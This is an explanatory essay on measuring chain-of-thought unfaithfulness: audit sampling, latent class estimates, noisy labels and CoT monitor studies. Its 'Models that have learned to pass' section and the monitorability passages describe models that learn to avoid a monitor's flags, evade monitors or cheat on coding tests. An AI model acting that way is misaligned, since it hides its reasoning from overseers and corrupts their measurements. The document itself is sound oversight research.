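Here m is the predicted probability that the explanation is unfaithful, given its probe results. R is 1 if the evaluator audits the explanation and 0 otherwise, and φ is the chance of an audit. An audited explanation that had a one-in-ten chance of being audited counts ten times. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, as long as the evaluator doesn't use an explanation's own label to compute its m and every explanation has some chance of an audit.

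Labels are most useful where the probes leave the most doubt. The best audit rate φ is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the probability that an explanation is unfaithful given its probe results. In the running example, an explanation that only probe A flags is 36% likely to be unfaithful, and one that none of the three probes flags is 2% likely. The evaluator should audit the first kind about four times as often as the second.

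The predictions can come from a table with one entry for each pattern of verdicts or from a simpler weighted combination. Seven yes-or-no probes have 128 possible patterns, and a small sample will miss many of them. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared the two approaches using seven judges, four benchmarks and different numbers of labels. The simpler combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 cases, 11 of them clearly. In artificial data where the truth depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, the full table had lower error once there were enough labels.

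### Error rates carried over from another model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system takes less work. Ameur and colleagues tested this approach on four simulated AI agents with different success rates. They corrected the success rates using the judge's exact error rates on the calibration data, so any remaining error came from applying those rates to other agents. The corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time. When they instead randomly audited each agent's own results, the bias was never more than 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

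The same mistake could make the less faithful of two models look more faithful. Suppose that one model's explanations are unfaithful 30% of the time and another's 35%. A probe has the same error rates as probe A on the first model, but its sensitivity is only 60% on the second. It flags 31% of the first model's explanations and 27.5% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with probe A's error rates, the estimates are 30% for the first model and 25% for the second.

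Measuring error rates separately for different kinds of case is a partial solution but requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted agents' runs into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use. With 600 calibration labels, the groups with enough labels covered only 21% of the new agent's runs, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, coverage rose to 80% and the error fell to 8 points. Auditing 12% of the new agent's own runs kept the error at about 2 points throughout.

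An overseer may also be tempted to check the results after every label and stop once they look decisive. In 200 simulated audits, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every case contained the true value throughout the audit only 54% of the time. A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed for repeated checking, did so 99.5% of the time.

### When the trusted label is wrong too

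All these results depend on correct labels, and getting them is the main obstacle to estimating faithfulness. Researchers can build cases where they know whether an explanation is faithful, but these cases are not a random sample of ordinary explanations. For a random sample, the available labels come from people reading the text, from interventions or from other probes, and all of these sources produce some wrong labels.

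Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show that intervals can miss the true value far too often when evaluators ignore this. They simulated 50,000 items, of which two people labelled about 10%, and then corrected an automatic classifier with the two people's combined label. In three increasingly difficult settings, the 95% intervals for prevalence contained the true value 82%, 57% and 43% of the time. The two people made related mistakes on hard items, so combining their labels didn't remove the errors.

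To solve this, they send a random subset of the labelled items to an expert adjudicator. They use the adjudicated items to correct the ordinary labels, and the ordinary labels to correct the classifier. This brought the intervals back to about 94% or 95% coverage, and in the easiest setting it reduced the typical error by a fifth compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. The subset must include some items on which the two people agree, because otherwise their shared mistakes go undetected.

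The correction still treats the adjudicator as right. Suppose the best available procedure for labelling explanations has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a model is unfaithful 2% of the time. An audit with this procedure will give an estimate of about 6.7%. More labels will only narrow the interval around 6.7%.

Careful readers can usually tell whether a chain of thought mentions a planted hint, because the answer is in the text. An evaluator could therefore have them audit a random sample and use their labels to correct Young's three classifiers. This would give a defensible rate of unmentioned hints, but an overseer shouldn't read it as the rate of unfaithful explanations.

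### A latent class estimate over a range of assumptions

A latent class model needs no labels, but its estimates depend on how the probes' errors are related. The toxicity paper reports how often each combination of verdicts occurred. It doesn't apply the three-test formulas to these figures, but doing so gives a prevalence of 51% and a sensitivity of 97% for GPT-4, compared with 65% and 79.5% from the experts' labels. Sampling error can't explain these differences. All three models flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, about 16 times as many as independent errors would produce.

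An evaluator can instead repeat the estimate under several assumptions about the dependence and report all the results. Take the version of the running example in which probes A and B share errors, with a covariance of 0.05 among both faithful and unfaithful explanations. The evaluator doesn't know this and tries four values:

| Assumed covariance | Prevalence | Probe A, sensitivity | Probe C, sensitivity |
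|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 89% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 32% | 85% | 54% |
| 0.05 (true value) | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.075 | 26% | 75% | 72% |

As before, the observed counts fit every row equally well, but they limit the covariance to about 0.097, because above that probe C's sensitivity would have to exceed 100%. At that limit the prevalence is 21%. An evaluator who believes that only A and B share errors, and that they do so equally in both groups, can therefore report a prevalence of 21% to 34% without knowing the covariance. The ranking of the probes is less secure, because A has the higher Youden index in the first three rows and C has it in the fourth.

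Ameur and colleagues do something similar by allowing the observed covariances and third moment to differ from the independence model's predictions by a set amount. In one simulation, the true success rate was 52.5% and the independence estimate was 50.2%. Allowing for the full amount of dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41% to 60%. They stress that the permitted amount must come from outside the three judges' verdicts, for example from cases labelled by people. Without such a source, they would report only the independence estimate and a curve showing how it changes, and would not rank the agents.

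For faithfulness, known cases are the obvious source, even if they are too artificial to provide exact error rates. But the range above also assumes that the hidden class is unfaithfulness, and trying different covariances cannot test that assumption.

### Why single verdicts are harder than rates

A wrong assumption that shifts a prevalence estimate by a few points can do much more damage to a verdict on one explanation. The table shows the chance that an explanation is unfaithful when all three probes flag it:

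| True prevalence | Independent errors | A and B share errors (covariance 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 96% |
| 10% | 95% | 85% |
| 2% | 77% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 46% | 21% |

At a prevalence of 2%, 10,000 explanations include 200 unfaithful ones. If errors are independent, all three probes flag 67 of these along with 20 faithful ones. With the shared errors, they flag 73 unfaithful explanations and 69 faithful ones. The extra 49 false alarms are only 0.5% of all explanations, so they would barely affect an overall rate, but they reduce the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful from 77% to 51%. The other 127 unfaithful explanations each pass at least one probe.

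An estimated rate of unfaithfulness can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because an evaluator can subtract the expected number of false alarms without knowing which flags are false. But the average error rate isn't enough to judge a single explanation. The judge in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* was less accurate on wrong answers than on right ones, so how much weight its flag deserves depends on whether the answer was right. Where unfaithfulness is rare, overseers can use the probes to decide which explanations to examine first, but a flag by itself is weak grounds for a finding against a model.

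### Models that have learned to pass

Error rates also change when a developer uses a probe to train a model or select its outputs. Suppose a developer has a model write up to three explanations for each answer and keeps the first one that probe A passes. Assume that all three are unfaithful if the first one is, and that the probe errs independently on each. The probe now catches an unfaithful explanation only if it flags all three, so its sensitivity drops from 80% to 51%. The overall flag rate falls from 31% to 15%. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimated prevalence of 8%, although 30% of the explanations are still unfaithful.

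Training could have a larger effect than selecting among the model's explanations, because it can change how the model writes them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) lists rewards based on a monitor's verdicts among the methods that researchers have already used to make chains of thought easier to monitor. After such training, the flag rate could fall because the model reports more of its reasoning or because it has merely learned to avoid being flagged, so a lower flag rate alone doesn't show that the problem has been reduced.

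A probe that the developer never used in training is a useful check only if it doesn't share errors with the one used in training. In the example with shared errors, probe B detects 70% of all unfaithful explanations but only 45% of those that probe A passes, so selecting explanations that pass A also weakens B. A fresh random audit would detect the change, unless the model has also learned to satisfy the procedure that supplies the labels.

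### Validation instead of accuracy

When no acceptable reference standard exists, Rutjes and colleagues recommend validating a test by checking whether its results are related to other clinical findings and to what later happens to patients, instead of estimating its sensitivity and specificity. With latent tuberculosis, for instance, researchers could follow people who test positive and count how many develop the active disease. Validation is gradual, and scientists and doctors have to agree on how much evidence is enough for clinical use. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge that the methods need further development.

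The closest equivalent for explanations is to ask whether they help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

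normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some knowledge other models lack.

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in roughly 6% to 15% of cases for the models in the paper's detailed breakdown. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these failures may reflect random variation in the models'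 answers.

This test avoids the main weakness of ordinary simulatability, because an explanation that only argues for the known answer won't help with a new case. But an unfaithful explanation can still predict answers well, as Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 does for other sums. To validate a probe this way, an evaluator could check whether the explanations the probe flags improve predictions less than those it passes. A difference would show that the flags matter in practice, but not how often they are right.

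#### Monitoring for a particular behaviour

Researchers who study monitorability instead test whether a monitor can detect a specific behaviour, such as cheating on a coding test, from a model's reasoning. They can often tell from the model's actions whether the behaviour occurred, which gives them a reference standard for measuring the monitor's sensitivity and specificity.

The choice of score still matters. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score for cases where researchers plant something in the input that helps a model succeed. The score is the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the planted help, divided by the minimum share that the help must have caused, and capped at 1. If a model succeeds 20% of the time without help and 80% with it, the help caused at least 75% of the successes. A monitor that attributes 60% of the successes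 to the help then scores 0.8. But a monitor that attributes every success to the help gets a perfect score, so an overseer would also need its false-alarm rate.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. They suggest that developers track these ratings as they change their training methods. A high rating describes a model's default behaviour, and they warn that it can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

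The most detailed results come from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave models maths problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. Many hint tests provide weaker evidence of this, because a model can get a question right on a second try without any clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 16 of the 52 multiple-choice questions that METR asked it again after it had got them wrong.

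Some clues were so complicated that the models couldn't use them without writing out the steps. In 21,272 chains of thought with such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked through it. Accepting either is a looser standard than most hint tests use. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the chains often failed, even with complicated clues.

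METR also built a detector that read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It did almost as well on simple clues, which models often used without mentioning them. An overseer may therefore be able to catch a particular behaviour even when the explanation is unfaithful.

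These figures come from an artificial setting. The cases with clues were problems too hard for the model, and those without clues were problems it could sometimes solve, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing hard problems from easier ones. METR also had to use unusual prompts to make the models rely on the clues.

Even with good labels, error rates measured on one set of examples may not hold on another. On the examples METR used to develop the detector, it correctly cleared 99.95% of the cases without clues, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. On new examples, the false-alarm rate was 3.8%. If a model used clues in 2% of cases, 98% of the detector's flags would be correct at the lower rate, but only 35% at the higher one.
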